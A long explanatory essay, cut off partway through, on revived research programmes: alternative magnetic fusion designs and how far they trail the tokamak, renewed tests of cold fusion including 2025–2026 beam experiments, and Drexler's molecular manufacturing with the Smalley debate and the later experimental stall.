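Princeton's main stellarator of the 1960s, Model C, lost its heat in about a ten-thousandth of a second. At a conference in 1968, Soviet physicists reported temperatures of about 10 million degrees in the T-3 tokamak, and many of their Western colleagues doubted the measurement. In 1969 a British team that had learned to use laser instruments on ZETA took one to Moscow and confirmed it. Princeton then rebuilt Model C as a tokamak, the ST, with much of the same equipment. Model C's best triple product had been 1.0 × 10¹⁴. The ST reached 6.8 × 10¹⁶ in 1971 and 2.4 × 10¹⁷ in 1972, which was 2,400 times Model C's best.

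There was strong evidence that tokamaks were better than the stellarators of the 1960s. But those stellarators leaked plasma for specific reasons that physicists later learned to avoid. Some coils were slightly misplaced, which distorted the magnetic field. A stellarator's field also varies in strength around the ring, so slow particles become trapped between two strong patches and drift outward. A tokamak's field is nearly the same all the way round, so these drifts mostly cancel.

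In the 1980s theorists found stellarator fields in which the drifts would also nearly cancel. Engineers could then start from the field they wanted and calculate the coils needed to produce it, which required computers that Spitzer never had. The German machine Wendelstein 7-X has fifty of these irregular, twisted coils, all superconducting. It cost more than €1 billion and started in December 2015, about nine years late.

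In 2017, Wendelstein 7-X reached 3.5 keV and a triple product of 6.2 × 10¹⁹. Craig Beidler and colleagues showed in 2021 that older stellarator designs of the same size could not have reached these temperatures, because drifting particles alone would have carried away more heat than the heaters supplied. The improvement was therefore due to the new coil shapes and not just to a bigger budget. Japan's Large Helical Device had achieved almost the same triple product in 2008, but at only 0.47 keV, which is far too cold for a power plant.

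In May 2025 Wendelstein 7-X sustained a high triple product for 43 seconds. Its operators said no tokamak had maintained such a high value for that long. Tokamaks still hold the records for short pulses by a wide margin.

### The magnetic mirror

A magnetic mirror is a straight tube with a stronger field at each end. As a particle spirals into the stronger field, more of its motion goes into circling and less into moving forward, until it stops and turns back. Particles that travel almost straight along the tube escape. If the field at the ends is R times as strong as in the middle, the share of particles that the mirror traps is

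√(1 − 1/R),

or 71% when R is 2 and 97% when R is 20. But collisions keep knocking trapped particles into directions in which they can escape, so the confinement time rises only with the logarithm of R. Going from 2 to 20 makes it about four times as long.

In the late 1970s American and Soviet physicists proposed adding a smaller mirror at each end of the tube. The plasma in these end cells would carry a positive charge and repel escaping nuclei. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California spent nine years and $372 million building MFTF-B, a large machine of this kind. It was finished in February 1986, and the Department of Energy shut it down almost immediately, before it had run any experiments. The American fusion budget was falling, and the department had decided to concentrate on the tokamak.

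The department had technical reasons too. The highest triple product that Wurzel and Hsu list for an American mirror before the closure is 3.0 × 10¹⁴, from Livermore's TMX-U in 1984. The Alcator C tokamak reached a value 400,000 times higher that year. Mirrors also seemed unable to keep their electrons hot, because heat flows quickly along the field lines to the ends of the tube.

A laboratory in Novosibirsk kept working on mirrors. Its GOL-3 machine reached a temperature of 2 keV and a triple product of 1.3 × 10¹⁸ in 2007, and in the 2010s its GDT mirror heated electrons to several times the temperature reached in earlier mirrors. GDT has simple round coils, while most earlier Western mirrors needed complicated ones to keep the plasma stable.

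Superconducting tape then made much stronger round coils possible. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building the SPARC tokamak, supplied two 17-tesla magnets for WHAM, a mirror at the University of Wisconsin that made its first plasma in July 2024. Wurzel and Hsu list no result from WHAM. MFTF-B cost far more than WHAM, so a modest result from WHAM would not show what the larger machine could have done.

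### The field-reversed configuration

A field-reversed configuration is a short, fat ring of plasma inside a straight chamber. Currents in the plasma produce most of the magnetic field that holds it together, so the machine can use fewer and simpler magnets. But the ring becomes harder to stabilise as it takes in more energy, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*.

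American sponsors cut most of their support for the design in the early 1990s, soon after the largest machine, LSX, started operating. LSX had reached a temperature of 0.55 keV and a triple product of 7.1 × 10¹⁶. John Slough of the University of Washington continued the work with small contracts from NASA and the Air Force for spacecraft propulsion. Two companies now lead the work.

TAE Technologies, in California, fires beams of fast atoms into the ring, where they become charged particles that circle in wide orbits and make the ring more stable. In 2021 its C-2W machine reached a temperature of about 3.5 keV and a triple product of 2.3 × 10¹⁷. In 2023 TAE heated the electrons to about 1 keV, apparently for the first time in this design. The company eventually wants to fuse hydrogen with boron, a reaction that releases few neutrons but needs temperatures of more than a billion degrees.

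Helion, in Washington state, grew out of Slough's work. Its machines form a ring of plasma at each end of a long chamber, fire the two rings at each other and compress the merged plasma with magnets, all in less than a millisecond. When the plasma expands again, it pushes against the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils. If each pulse puts 100 units of energy into the plasma and the coils recover 95% of the energy there at the end, fusion has to add only about 5 units for the machine to break even. It has to add about 18 units if the coils recover 85%, and 100 if they recover 50%. Helion could therefore succeed with a much lower gain than a tokamak plant needs, provided that the recovery works and the fusion energy stays in the plasma. Deuterium-tritium fusion loses most of its energy to neutrons, so Helion ultimately wants to use deuterium and helium-3. Helium-3 is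 rare, and fusing it with deuterium requires about 200 million degrees.

In February 2026 Helion announced that its seventh prototype, Polaris, had reached 150 million degrees, or about 13 keV, and had fused deuterium and tritium. *How we conducted and measured D-T fusion* (Hua, 2026) describes several detectors that picked up the high-energy neutrons or helium nuclei from this reaction. These detections are good evidence that fusion took place, but Hua, who works for Helion, gives no density, confinement time or total yield, so outsiders cannot calculate a triple product. Hua also says the remaining work includes forming larger, more stable rings. Wurzel and Hsu include neither Polaris nor its predecessor, Trenta, but they include a 2010 machine by Slough's group that merged two rings in the same way and reached 0.85 keV and a triple product of 4.4 × 10¹⁶.

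Slough has since split with Helion and now thinks that firing the rings together so fast makes them lose their magnetic field before much fusion can occur. The German physicist Karl Lackner and colleagues object to Helion's assumption that the nuclei stay much hotter than the electrons, which would reduce the energy lost as radiation. They calculate that collisions would bring the two temperatures closer together than Helion assumes. David Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, replied in Scientific American that Slough's models are out of date and that many instabilities have no time to grow in such short pulses. The company gives a similar answer to Lackner. Both replies depend on timing, and Helion could support them by publishing measurements of how the density and both temperatures change during a pulse.

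Helion has also changed its targets. It first said that Polaris could produce net electricity, more than the machine consumes, as early as 2024. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the aim is now only to demonstrate some electricity from fusion. Helion explained that "net electricity" had been poorly defined, although the term is common in the industry. Lakatos would have counted a redefined milestone against a programme. The company's first power plant, Orion, will not reach full output in 2028, and an executive mentioned 2029 or 2030. Orion is under construction, although Helion has not settled the first steps of the process. The company is also building a test machine less than an eighth the size of Polaris. GeekWire reports that the machine's first experiments will study how the rings form and merge, because recent results raised new questions.

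### General Fusion's lithium wall

General Fusion, a Canadian company, has revived another old idea. In the 1970s the US Naval Research Laboratory planned a reactor called LINUS, in which a collapsing wall of liquid metal would compress a magnetised plasma. General Fusion compresses a small, nearly spherical tokamak plasma inside a collapsing lithium cylinder. This heats the plasma only if the cylinder collapses faster than the heat escapes.

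In 2018, in the best experiment of an earlier series, the company compressed a plasma in 139 microseconds, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50, so their temperature did not rise. Its newer machine, LM26, compresses the plasma over about 3 milliseconds, and the electrons' confinement time is 6 milliseconds at the start. Howard, Krotez and colleagues (2026) report in *Compressional heating above 1 keV on the LM26 magnetized target fusion machine* that the electron temperature rose from 0.20 to 1.18 keV in their best shot. A second instrument measured 1.09 keV slightly earlier in the same compression. The previous best shot had reached 0.67 keV with similar settings.

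The nuclei, which must be hot to fuse, reached just 0.46 keV, while the company had planned to reach 10 keV in 2025. The temperature dropped sharply soon after its peak, apparently because particles from outside had entered the plasma and it had become unstable. Howard and colleagues calculated the nuclei's temperature from the number of neutrons, a method that would overestimate it if a few fast nuclei produced most of the neutrons, as in ZETA. They argue that collisions had time to even out the energies, but suspect that leftover fast nuclei inflated their early readings. Outsiders can examine this reasoning because the company published its methods and margins of error, which Helion has not done for Polaris.

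### How far the revived designs trail

The table gives the highest triple product that Wurzel and Hsu list for each design and the temperature reached in the same experiment. The last two columns compare that triple product with the tokamak's record. Polaris is included only for its announced temperature.

| Design | Best result | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Tokamak record is higher by | Tokamaks reached this level by |
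|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak | TFTR, 1995 | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | – | – |
| Stellarator | Wendelstein 7-X, 2017 | 3.5 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 13 times | 1984 |
| Magnetic mirror | GOL-3, 2007 | 2 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 610 times | 1974 |
| Z-pinch | FuZE, 2022 | 2.4 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 660 times | 1974 |
| Field-reversed configuration | C-2W, 2021 | 3.5 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,400 times | 1972 |
| Field-reversed configuration | Polaris, 2026 (company announcement) | 13 | No published data | – | – |

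A plasma must be hotter than about 50 million degrees, or 4.3 keV, before fusion can outweigh its radiation losses. The published temperatures for all four designs are below that threshold, though Helion has announced a temperature well above it.

### Neglect or a limit of the design

Sponsors dropped these designs largely because the tokamak was ahead, so the later lack of progress is weak evidence about what they could achieve. MFTF-B never ran, so it produced no evidence about mirrors, and few attempts of any size followed its closure. An early lag behind the tokamak can also be misleading. The stellarator's best triple product has risen about 620,000-fold since Model C, mostly after many physicists had dismissed the design. Comparing records also favours the design with the largest machines. Wendelstein 7-X used about 5 megawatts of heating for its record, less than a third as much as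 TFTR.

Some of the designs are no longer neglected. Helion and TAE, which both develop field-reversed configurations, have raised $1.5 billion and more than $1.3 billion, each roughly what the Wendelstein 7-X stellarator cost to build. The stellarator is now within a factor of 13 of the tokamak's record, while the best published result from a field-reversed configuration is still 3,400 times below it. Princeton passed the field-reversed configuration's level in 1972 with a rebuilt stellarator. Part of the companies' money went into factories and a power plant, and much of it arrived recently, but a lack of funds is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

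The speed of progress after a restart helps distinguish between the two explanations. If neglect was the main problem, a revived design should improve about as quickly as the tokamak did from the same level. Tokamaks improved about 65-fold in the five years after T-3's 1969 result. TAE's triple product rose by a similar factor, nearly 60-fold, between 2017 and 2021, but it started below the level LSX had reached in 1993. By August 2025, TAE had published no higher value. Zap's triple product rose more than fivefold between 2018 and 2022, a gain that took tokamaks two years from about the same level.

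Suppose a forecaster initially gave a 50% chance that a field-reversed configuration could hold its heat well enough for a power plant. The idle years should hardly change this estimate. After nearly $3 billion of private funding, the chance that no published result would have come within a factor of 100 of the tokamak's record might be 95% if the design cannot work and 60% if it can. The second figure is high because Helion publishes so little and needs a lower gain than a tokamak. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which lowers the probability that the design can work from 50% to 39%. A single paper reporting Polaris's density and confinement time could move the estimate further, in either direction.

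The same calculation would barely lower the estimate for mirrors, because so few people have worked on them since 1986. A forecaster should have raised the estimate for stellarators after 2017, when Wendelstein 7-X confirmed a prediction that physicists had made decades before. The Z-pinch is harder to judge because, although its results have improved steadily, nobody has yet directly measured how long a pinch like FuZE's keeps its heat.

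The revivals also affect the forecast for fusion power as a whole. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that the number of private fusion companies has doubled in five years to more than 50. If four designs each had a 10% chance of leading to a commercial plant, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 34%. The chances are not independent, because most of the designs need both tritium and materials that can withstand neutrons, and a lack of either would stop several designs at once. If all four succeeded or failed together, the probability would be 10%, so the true figure lies between 10% and 34%.

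## Cold fusion: renewed tests of a rejected claim

Physicists can produce the reaction used in stellarators, mirrors and other hot-fusion designs at will, but it is uncertain whether a machine can get useful energy from it. Cold fusion faces a more basic doubt, because the claimed effect may not exist. Since 2015 the subject has gained new sponsors and researchers and has appeared in leading journals, but most of this activity provides little evidence about whether the original claim was right.

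### What Fleischmann and Pons claimed

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a small laboratory cell. They had passed a current between platinum and palladium electrodes in heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium. Palladium absorbs large amounts of hydrogen, so the current gradually packed the palladium electrode with deuterium. The cell warmed from 30 to 50 °C, according to *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021). Fleischmann and Pons calculated that neither the current nor any chemical reaction could account for all the heat, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the palladium.

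### The barrier and the missing neutrons

Nuclei repel each other and typically have to come within about 0.00001 nanometres to fuse. In a molecule of deuterium gas they are 0.074 nanometres apart, and Greco notes that a Sun's mass of this gas would produce about one fusion a year. The nearest deuterium atoms in palladium are even further apart, at 0.17 nanometres.

Quantum mechanics allows nuclei to tunnel through the barrier without the energy to climb over it. When two deuterium nuclei collide, the chance of tunnelling is roughly proportional to

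exp(−√(986/(E + U))).

Here E is the collision energy in keV. U represents screening, in which nearby electrons partly shield the nuclei from each other, with the same effect as a little extra collision energy. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (Czerski, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured U of about 0.4 keV in palladium.

| Collision energy | Tunnelling factor without screening | With U = 0.4 keV |
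|---|---|---|
| 15 keV | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.5 keV | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.25 keV | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.000025 keV (room temperature) | about 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²² |

Screening has little effect at high energies but an enormous effect at low ones. The last figure relies on the very uncertain assumption that screening measured with fast beams applies equally to nuclei at room temperature.

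The reaction products were a more serious problem. About half of all deuterium fusions produce a neutron and helium-3, and nearly all the rest produce a proton and tritium. Only about one in ten million produces helium-4 and a gamma ray. One watt of fusion heat would require more than 10¹² reactions a second, and the neutrons would kill anyone who worked beside the cell for a few hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons a second, about one twenty-millionth of what one watt of fusion would produce, and physicists soon found faults in that measurement.

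Supporters answered that deuterium behaves differently in palladium, fusing almost entirely into helium-4 and passing its energy to the metal as heat. For this to be true, deuterium nuclei in the metal must overcome their electrical repulsion, the rarest of their fusion reactions must become the most common, and that reaction must no longer emit its usual gamma ray.

### Failed replications and two government reviews

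Within weeks, laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. Sandia National Laboratories ran cells for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons, according to a summary for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989). Sandia's neutron detectors did give some false positives, which suggests how other groups could have convinced themselves that they had seen fusion.

A panel spent six months studying cold fusion for the Department of Energy. Of 18 experiments it examined, 13 had found no excess heat, and most of the positive results came from open cells. The current in an open cell splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, which carry away 1.5 watts for every ampere of current if they escape. Researchers counted this loss as part of the cell's energy output. But if a fifth of the gas recombined inside the cell, a one-ampere experiment would appear to produce 0.3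 watts of excess heat. A closed cell avoids the problem by recombining all the gas and measuring the heat. The panel found no convincing evidence of a new nuclear process and advised against a special programme, though it supported funding for individual peer-reviewed experiments.

Work continued on a small scale, increasingly under the name "low-energy nuclear reactions". The US Navy began a programme at three laboratories in 1992. Ventura (2026), in *Cold Fusion & LENR*, an interview on an enthusiasts' website, reports that the Navy's China Lake laboratory measured excess power in about 30% of experiments, typically 5–10% of the input. The Naval Research Laboratory measured none above 0.2 watts. It later spent about eight years on the subject, and its electrochemical cells produced unexplained heat less than 6% of the time, according to *Low energy nuclear reaction research at the naval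 research laboratory* (2013).

In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 scientists to assess the newer evidence. Its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) describes them as about evenly split on whether the excess power was real. Two thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions found it inconclusive, and one reviewer found it convincing. Supporters had reported helium-4 in five of sixteen cells that gave excess heat, but the amounts were close to background levels and the helium could have come from the air. Most reviewers, including some who accepted the evidence for excess power, said that the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in over a decade of work. None wanted a dedicated federal programme, but nearly all thought agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals.

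### The Google programme and the ARPA-E grants

In 2015 Google began paying researchers at several North American universities and Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, to test cold fusion again. The programme cost about $10 million. The researchers ran 420 tests of more recent claims that metal powders heated in hydrogen produce excess heat, and found no excess heat. They also bombarded palladium with pulses of deuterium ions and found no sign of the tritium that earlier researchers had reported.

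Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues (2019) also tried to pack palladium with as much deuterium as possible. Supporters say the effect needs roughly nine deuterium atoms for every ten of palladium, and the team could not make stable samples at that concentration. Their failure to find heat is therefore stronger evidence against the powder claims than against the original palladium claim. Their paper, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, concluded that their efforts "have yet to yield any evidence of such an effect".

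ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, awarded another $10 million to eight teams in February 2023. Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) reported that the agency wanted to "break the stalemate". The University of Michigan received $1.1 million to check claims of excess heat with a calorimeter sensitive to millionths of a watt and look for nuclear products from the same samples. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $2 million to look for neutrons from metals loaded with hydrogen and struck by lasers. ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions Project Descriptions* (2025) shows that the agency also paid for radiation detectors for the other teams to use, which addressed a weakness of many earlier experiments.

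### The 2025 result in *Nature*

In August 2025 Curtis Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia (UBC), which had taken part in the Google programme, reported that electrochemistry could raise the rate of deuterium fusion. UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) describes the group's benchtop accelerator, which fires deuterium ions at a palladium target while an electrochemical cell attached to the target pushes in more deuterium. According to UBC, one volt achieves what would otherwise take about 800 atmospheres of pressure. Switching on the cell raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%. The team measured this by counting neutrons, so the result does not depend on measuring heat, which is difficult.

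The experiment shows that a beam causes more fusion when it has more deuterium to hit. The collisions had energies of 15 keV or more, about 600,000 times the typical energy of particles at room temperature. A physicist who rejected the 1989 claim entirely would still have expected more deuterium to increase fusion. According to Nature Asia, the reactor produced about a billionth of a watt of fusion power from 15 watts of input. The experiment gives no evidence of excess heat, or of fusion in palladium without a beam.

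The science writer Philip Ball described the team as vindicated. That description fits their argument that hydrogen in palladium deserved study whether or not it fused, but it does not extend to Fleischmann and Pons.

### An unexpected plateau in 2026

A more surprising result appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2026. Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues had first released it as a preprint, *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (2025). ARPA-E funded the work, and two senior members of the team, Jeremy Munday and Thomas Schenkel, had come to the field through the Google programme.

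The experiment used palladium and titanium foils a quarter of a millimetre thick. One side of each foil faced an electrochemical cell that loaded it with deuterium, and the other faced a deuterium beam in a vacuum. As the collision energy decreased from 6.5 keV, the fusion rate fell steeply, as expected. Below about 2.5 keV, the rate stayed roughly constant down to 0.25 keV, where it was more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for bare nuclei.

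That ratio is so large mainly because the predicted rate is so small. As the energy drops from 2.5 to 0.25 keV, the tunnelling factor without screening falls by more than 10¹⁸, so a rate that stays constant over that range ends up exceeding the prediction by that factor. The actual rate is still far too low to produce useful energy.

The experiment also included a near-repeat of the 1989 cell. When the researchers turned off the beam but kept loading deuterium, the proton signal dropped to the background level. With the beam on, they detected both protons and neutrons, and loading raised the two signals by similar amounts. These results do not support the idea that fusion in palladium stops producing neutrons.

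Physicists disagree about the cause of the plateau. Karahadian and colleagues suggest that screening is unusually strong in the damaged surface of the foil. Czerski and colleagues at the University of Szczecin in Poland, who had seen a plateau earlier, think each beam particle briefly melts a track a few nanometres wide, where deuterium nuclei already in the metal fuse with each other at about 800 °C. Their main evidence is that the energy of the protons in the plateau hardly changes with the speed of the beam, as it would if the beam's own nuclei were fusing. The model fits palladium and zirconium well, but to fit titanium, they have to assume that screening in the hot tracks is about fifteen times as strong as the value they measured.

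Fusion between slow-moving nuclei would be much closer to the 1989 claim than ordinary beam fusion is. But the reaction rate that Czerski and colleagues calculate seems to imply at least a hundred million fusions a second in a cubic centimetre of loaded metal at 800 °C. Researchers could test whether heat alone is enough by heating the metal without a beam and counting the particles. If none appeared, either the beam contributes something besides heat, perhaps damage to the crystal, or the explanation is wrong.

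Czerski told Physics World that the research might eventually lead to a new energy source. Munday expects compact neutron sources first. The plateau is good evidence that the standard calculation leaves something out at low energies, which slightly weakens the objection based on the barrier. It does not directly support the claim of excess heat.

### New money, new people and new results

A revival can bring new money, new people or a new result, and a forecaster should treat them differently. Sponsors consider the possible benefits as well as the odds of success. Tom Darden, an American industrialist who invested in cold fusion, said in 2015 that he had been "not especially optimistic" but found the possible benefits compelling. ARPA-E's director said the agency wanted to learn whether the area showed promise or to show conclusively that it did not. Both could reasonably have spent the same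 money if the effect were not real, so their spending is little evidence that it is.

The arrival of new researchers is also weak evidence, for a similar reason. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* describes how its author became interested after reading the Google team's 2019 article, which reported no cold fusion. People also join a field because there is funding, or because others have joined. Their arrival would be stronger evidence if they had seen strong unpublished data, but then a forecaster should ask for the data.

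American intelligence analysts came close to treating interest in cold fusion as evidence that it worked. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technology Forecast* (2009) was subtitled "Worldwide Research on Low-Energy Nuclear Reactions Increasing and Gaining Acceptance". Research may well have been increasing, but neither the Google programme nor the later beam experiments confirmed the claimed heat.

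By 2015, the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi's "E-Cat" reactor had made cold fusion look like a reviving field. It had Darden's backing, an American patent and two favourable reports from Swedish and Italian physicists. The philosopher Huw Price thought the field was probably "going to be mainstream soon". In 2016, the expert appointed to assess a year-long test gave a strongly positive verdict, but Darden's company was unconvinced and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, and the two sides settled in 2017. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) admits that neither the evidence from the lawsuit nor a later demonstration inspired much confidence.

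A new result changes the estimate only if it would be surprising without cold fusion. A few per cent of excess heat is not very surprising, because calibration errors can produce it. A company's progress report is not very surprising either. The Indian firm Hylenr (2026) announced in September that it had completed the first phase of an independent validation study at Texas A&M University, but completing a phase does not establish an effect. In November the French physicist Jean-Paul Biberian told Ventura (2026) that 10 grams of metal powder had produced 10 watts of excess heat. That result would be important if other laboratories measured it with their own equipment.

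Heat and the right amount of helium would be much harder to explain away than heat alone. If deuterium fused into helium-4, one watt for a day would produce about 2 × 10¹⁶ helium atoms, about the number in 170 cubic centimetres of air. Researchers could rule out a leak that large in a well-sealed cell. If several laboratories found heat and helium in the expected proportion, but neither with ordinary water, a forecaster should raise the estimate sharply.

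### Is it worth testing again?

Price makes the strongest case for more tests. Investigating cold fusion wastes a little time and money if it is false, but ignoring it deprives the world of a cheap, clean source of energy if it is real. He argues that the subject is in a "reputation trap", in which anyone who takes it seriously risks being dismissed along with it. Scientists then ignore new positive results because the early replications failed, although such results should reopen the question.

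The expected return can support his position even if success is very unlikely. A $10 million programme with a one in 100,000 chance of finding an energy source worth $1 trillion would break even on average. Testing can also be useful when the original claim is false. The Google programme, for example, brought together some of the people who later found the plateau.

But the same calculation would justify testing almost any claim with a large enough promised reward, and nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 100,000 from one in ten billion. Money and skilled people also have other uses. In a 2016 editorial that Price quotes, *New Scientist* saw "no compelling reason to think cold fusion will work" and wanted to leave the risk to private investors. Price replied that a small chance is enough when the need is great. This is a good answer to people who demand proof before any test, but it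 doesn't show that cold fusion deserves the money more than other unlikely claims.

If stigma prevented good experiments, the lack of a confirmed result is weaker evidence against cold fusion. But research never fully stopped. Physics Today reported before the 2004 review that perhaps several hundred people worldwide were working on it, and the Navy, Google and ARPA-E have all paid for experiments. Price's complaint that scientists refuse to look is less persuasive now that Google's team has published 420 negative tests in *Nature*.

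The 2004 reviewers' advice still seems reasonable. They favoured individual experiments that could settle a specific question, and several warned that researchers were unlikely to learn much by repeating the kind of work done over the previous fifteen years.

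## Molecular manufacturing: from Drexler's forecast to the experiments of 2026

Critics of cold fusion doubt that the claimed effect exists at all, but molecular machines are known to build things to a plan, because the ribosomes in every living cell assemble proteins that way. Critics of molecular manufacturing doubt that engineers can do the same with stiff, diamond-like machines and scale it up to large products. Work towards such machines had almost vanished from the journals by the mid-2010s. Between December 2025 and June 2026, a company in Ottawa reported experiments that achieved several of the first steps.

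### The goal and the forecasts

Chemists usually mix large numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed a more controlled method in two books, *Engines of Creation* (1986) for general readers and *Nanosystems* (1992) for engineers. A machine would hold a reactive molecule, press it against a chosen spot on a workpiece and pull back, leaving some of the molecule's atoms behind. Drexler called this mechanosynthesis. A nanofactory would combine vast numbers of these machines to make human-scale products, and *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes one possible layout.

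Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, goes through the performance that Drexler calculated. The main figures are:

- positioning of reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms in diamond
- more than a million operations a second by each device
- assembly of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours
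- production systems that can double their own capital stock in the same time
- computers that carry out 10¹⁶ instructions a second for each watt of power
- components with a tensile strength above 50 gigapascals, more than twenty times that of very strong steel.

A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that places a million atoms a second places 10¹⁰ of them in 10,000 seconds, so building the kilogram in that time would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Drexler's design for a positioning arm has about four million atoms, so that many arms would weigh about 0.4 grams. But nobody could make them one at a time, so the machines would have to build more machines. Starting from one arm and doubling every 10,000 seconds, they would reach the required number after 52 doublings, or about six days.

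Drexler preferred diamond and similar materials because they are stiff. Heat makes every part jitter, and the typical size of the jitter is

σ = √(kT/s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the stiffness of the part that holds the tool. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre keeps the jitter to about 0.02 nanometres. With a hundredth of that stiffness the jitter is 0.2 nanometres, and the tool would often hit the wrong atom.

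In 1986 Drexler expected molecular manufacturing to take about thirty years, and in the mid-1990s he was still giving 2015 as a rough date. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted "full molecular nanotechnology" by around 2025. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two American researchers who had taken up Drexler's programme, planned it in four stages: getting single reactions to work, assembling complex structures under computer control, running many tools in parallel, and building a nanofactory. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. All these dates except 2030 have passed, and nobody has built even a simple machine part in this way.

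### Smalley's objections and Drexler's answers

Drexler's most prominent opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms. Smalley attacked the idea of molecular manufacturing in *Scientific American* in September 2001. They argued until December 2003, when *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their last exchange.

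Smalley called one of his objections "fat fingers". An atom that changes bonds in a chemical reaction interacts with perhaps ten atoms around it. He thought a machine would need a separate manipulator to control each of them, and that the manipulators, being made of atoms themselves, would not all fit into so small a space. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that a machine only has to bring two reactive groups together at the right place and angle, because chemical bonds already hold the neighbouring atoms in position. According to Rintamaki, Drexler thought a tool needed only about three atoms at the reaction site.

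Smalley also predicted a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would bond to the manipulator and not come off. Drexler cited experiments in which physicists had already used microscope tips to put single atoms where they wanted. In 2003 a Japanese group went further, removing single silicon atoms from a surface and putting them back using mechanical force alone.

Drexler had pointed to enzymes and ribosomes as evidence that precise assembly does not require fingers. Smalley replied that machines using enzymes would need water and could make only the kinds of material that living things make, not steel or computer chips. If the machines did not use enzymes, he said, Drexler had to explain what would guide the reactions, because pushing two molecules together does not usually produce the desired reaction. Drexler answered that his machines would work in a vacuum, where accurate positioning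 would guide the reactions.

Drexler and Smalley also argued about danger. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had described "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves until they consume the living world, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy made the idea famous in *Wired* magazine. Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children. That accusation had no bearing on whether the machines were feasible, and if they were impossible, as Smalley claimed, there was no reason to fear them.

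The fat-fingers objection fails because it applies to a machine that Drexler had not designed, but the sticky-fingers objection identifies a real problem. A tool must hold its cargo tightly enough to carry it but loosely enough to release it, and in 2003 neither man could show how often a tool would succeed. In an early simulation by Freitas, Merkle and colleagues, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip left a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface in only one attempt out of five, and a version with silicon atoms never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, but only an experiment could show which simulation was right.

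### Ten months on diamond

Freitas and Merkle founded the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of mostly theoretical researchers, in 2001. By 2008 they had calculated a set of tools and reactions that could, in principle, build simple diamond structures and make and recharge the tools themselves. In August that year the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced that the British government's research council had awarded £1.53 million over five years to Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, to test these predictions. His team was the only experimental one in the collaboration. Moriarty had criticised the proposals in detail, asking, for example, how an experimenter could find one molecule-sized tool with another, but he thought the calculations deserved a test.

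His group gave up on diamond after ten months, having obtained only a few blurred images of the surface. A microscope tip often loses its shape when it touches something. On silicon, an experimenter can repair it with a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, while silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200 °C with an electric current. The group switched to silicon and learned to flip pairs of surface atoms between two positions by force alone. Each pair acted as a tiny mechanical switch, but the group did not build anything.

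In 2023 a computational physicist reviewed research on diamond mechanosynthesis and called it "fairly dead". The reviewer had found hardly any publications after 2013 and guessed that nanofactories, if they were possible at all, would take at least sixty years at the current rate. The reviewer also defended dead research directions, noting that most ideas that look good on paper fail in the laboratory. In the reviewer's view, Freitas and his colleagues had a plan, sound theoretical reasons for it and a way to test it, and their work could still leave useful techniques behind. The reviewer added that the subject might revive if somebody invented a better way to image the surface.

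### Three explanations for the stall

The British physicist Richard Jones, a long-standing critic of Drexler's designs, wrote *The slow road to digital matter* about twenty years after Kurzweil's forecast. In it he considers political, practical and conceptual explanations for the lack of progress.

Many of Drexler's supporters prefer the political explanation, in which established scientists shut the idea out and kept the money for conventional materials research. They have some evidence. The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Rintamaki says nearly all of its money went to the kind of chemistry Smalley favoured. No agency funded the development plan Drexler helped write in 2007. When he published another book in 2013, *Chemical & Engineering News* titled its review "Delusions of Grandeur". Rintamaki thinks the loss of scientific momentum did even more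 harm than the lack of funding.

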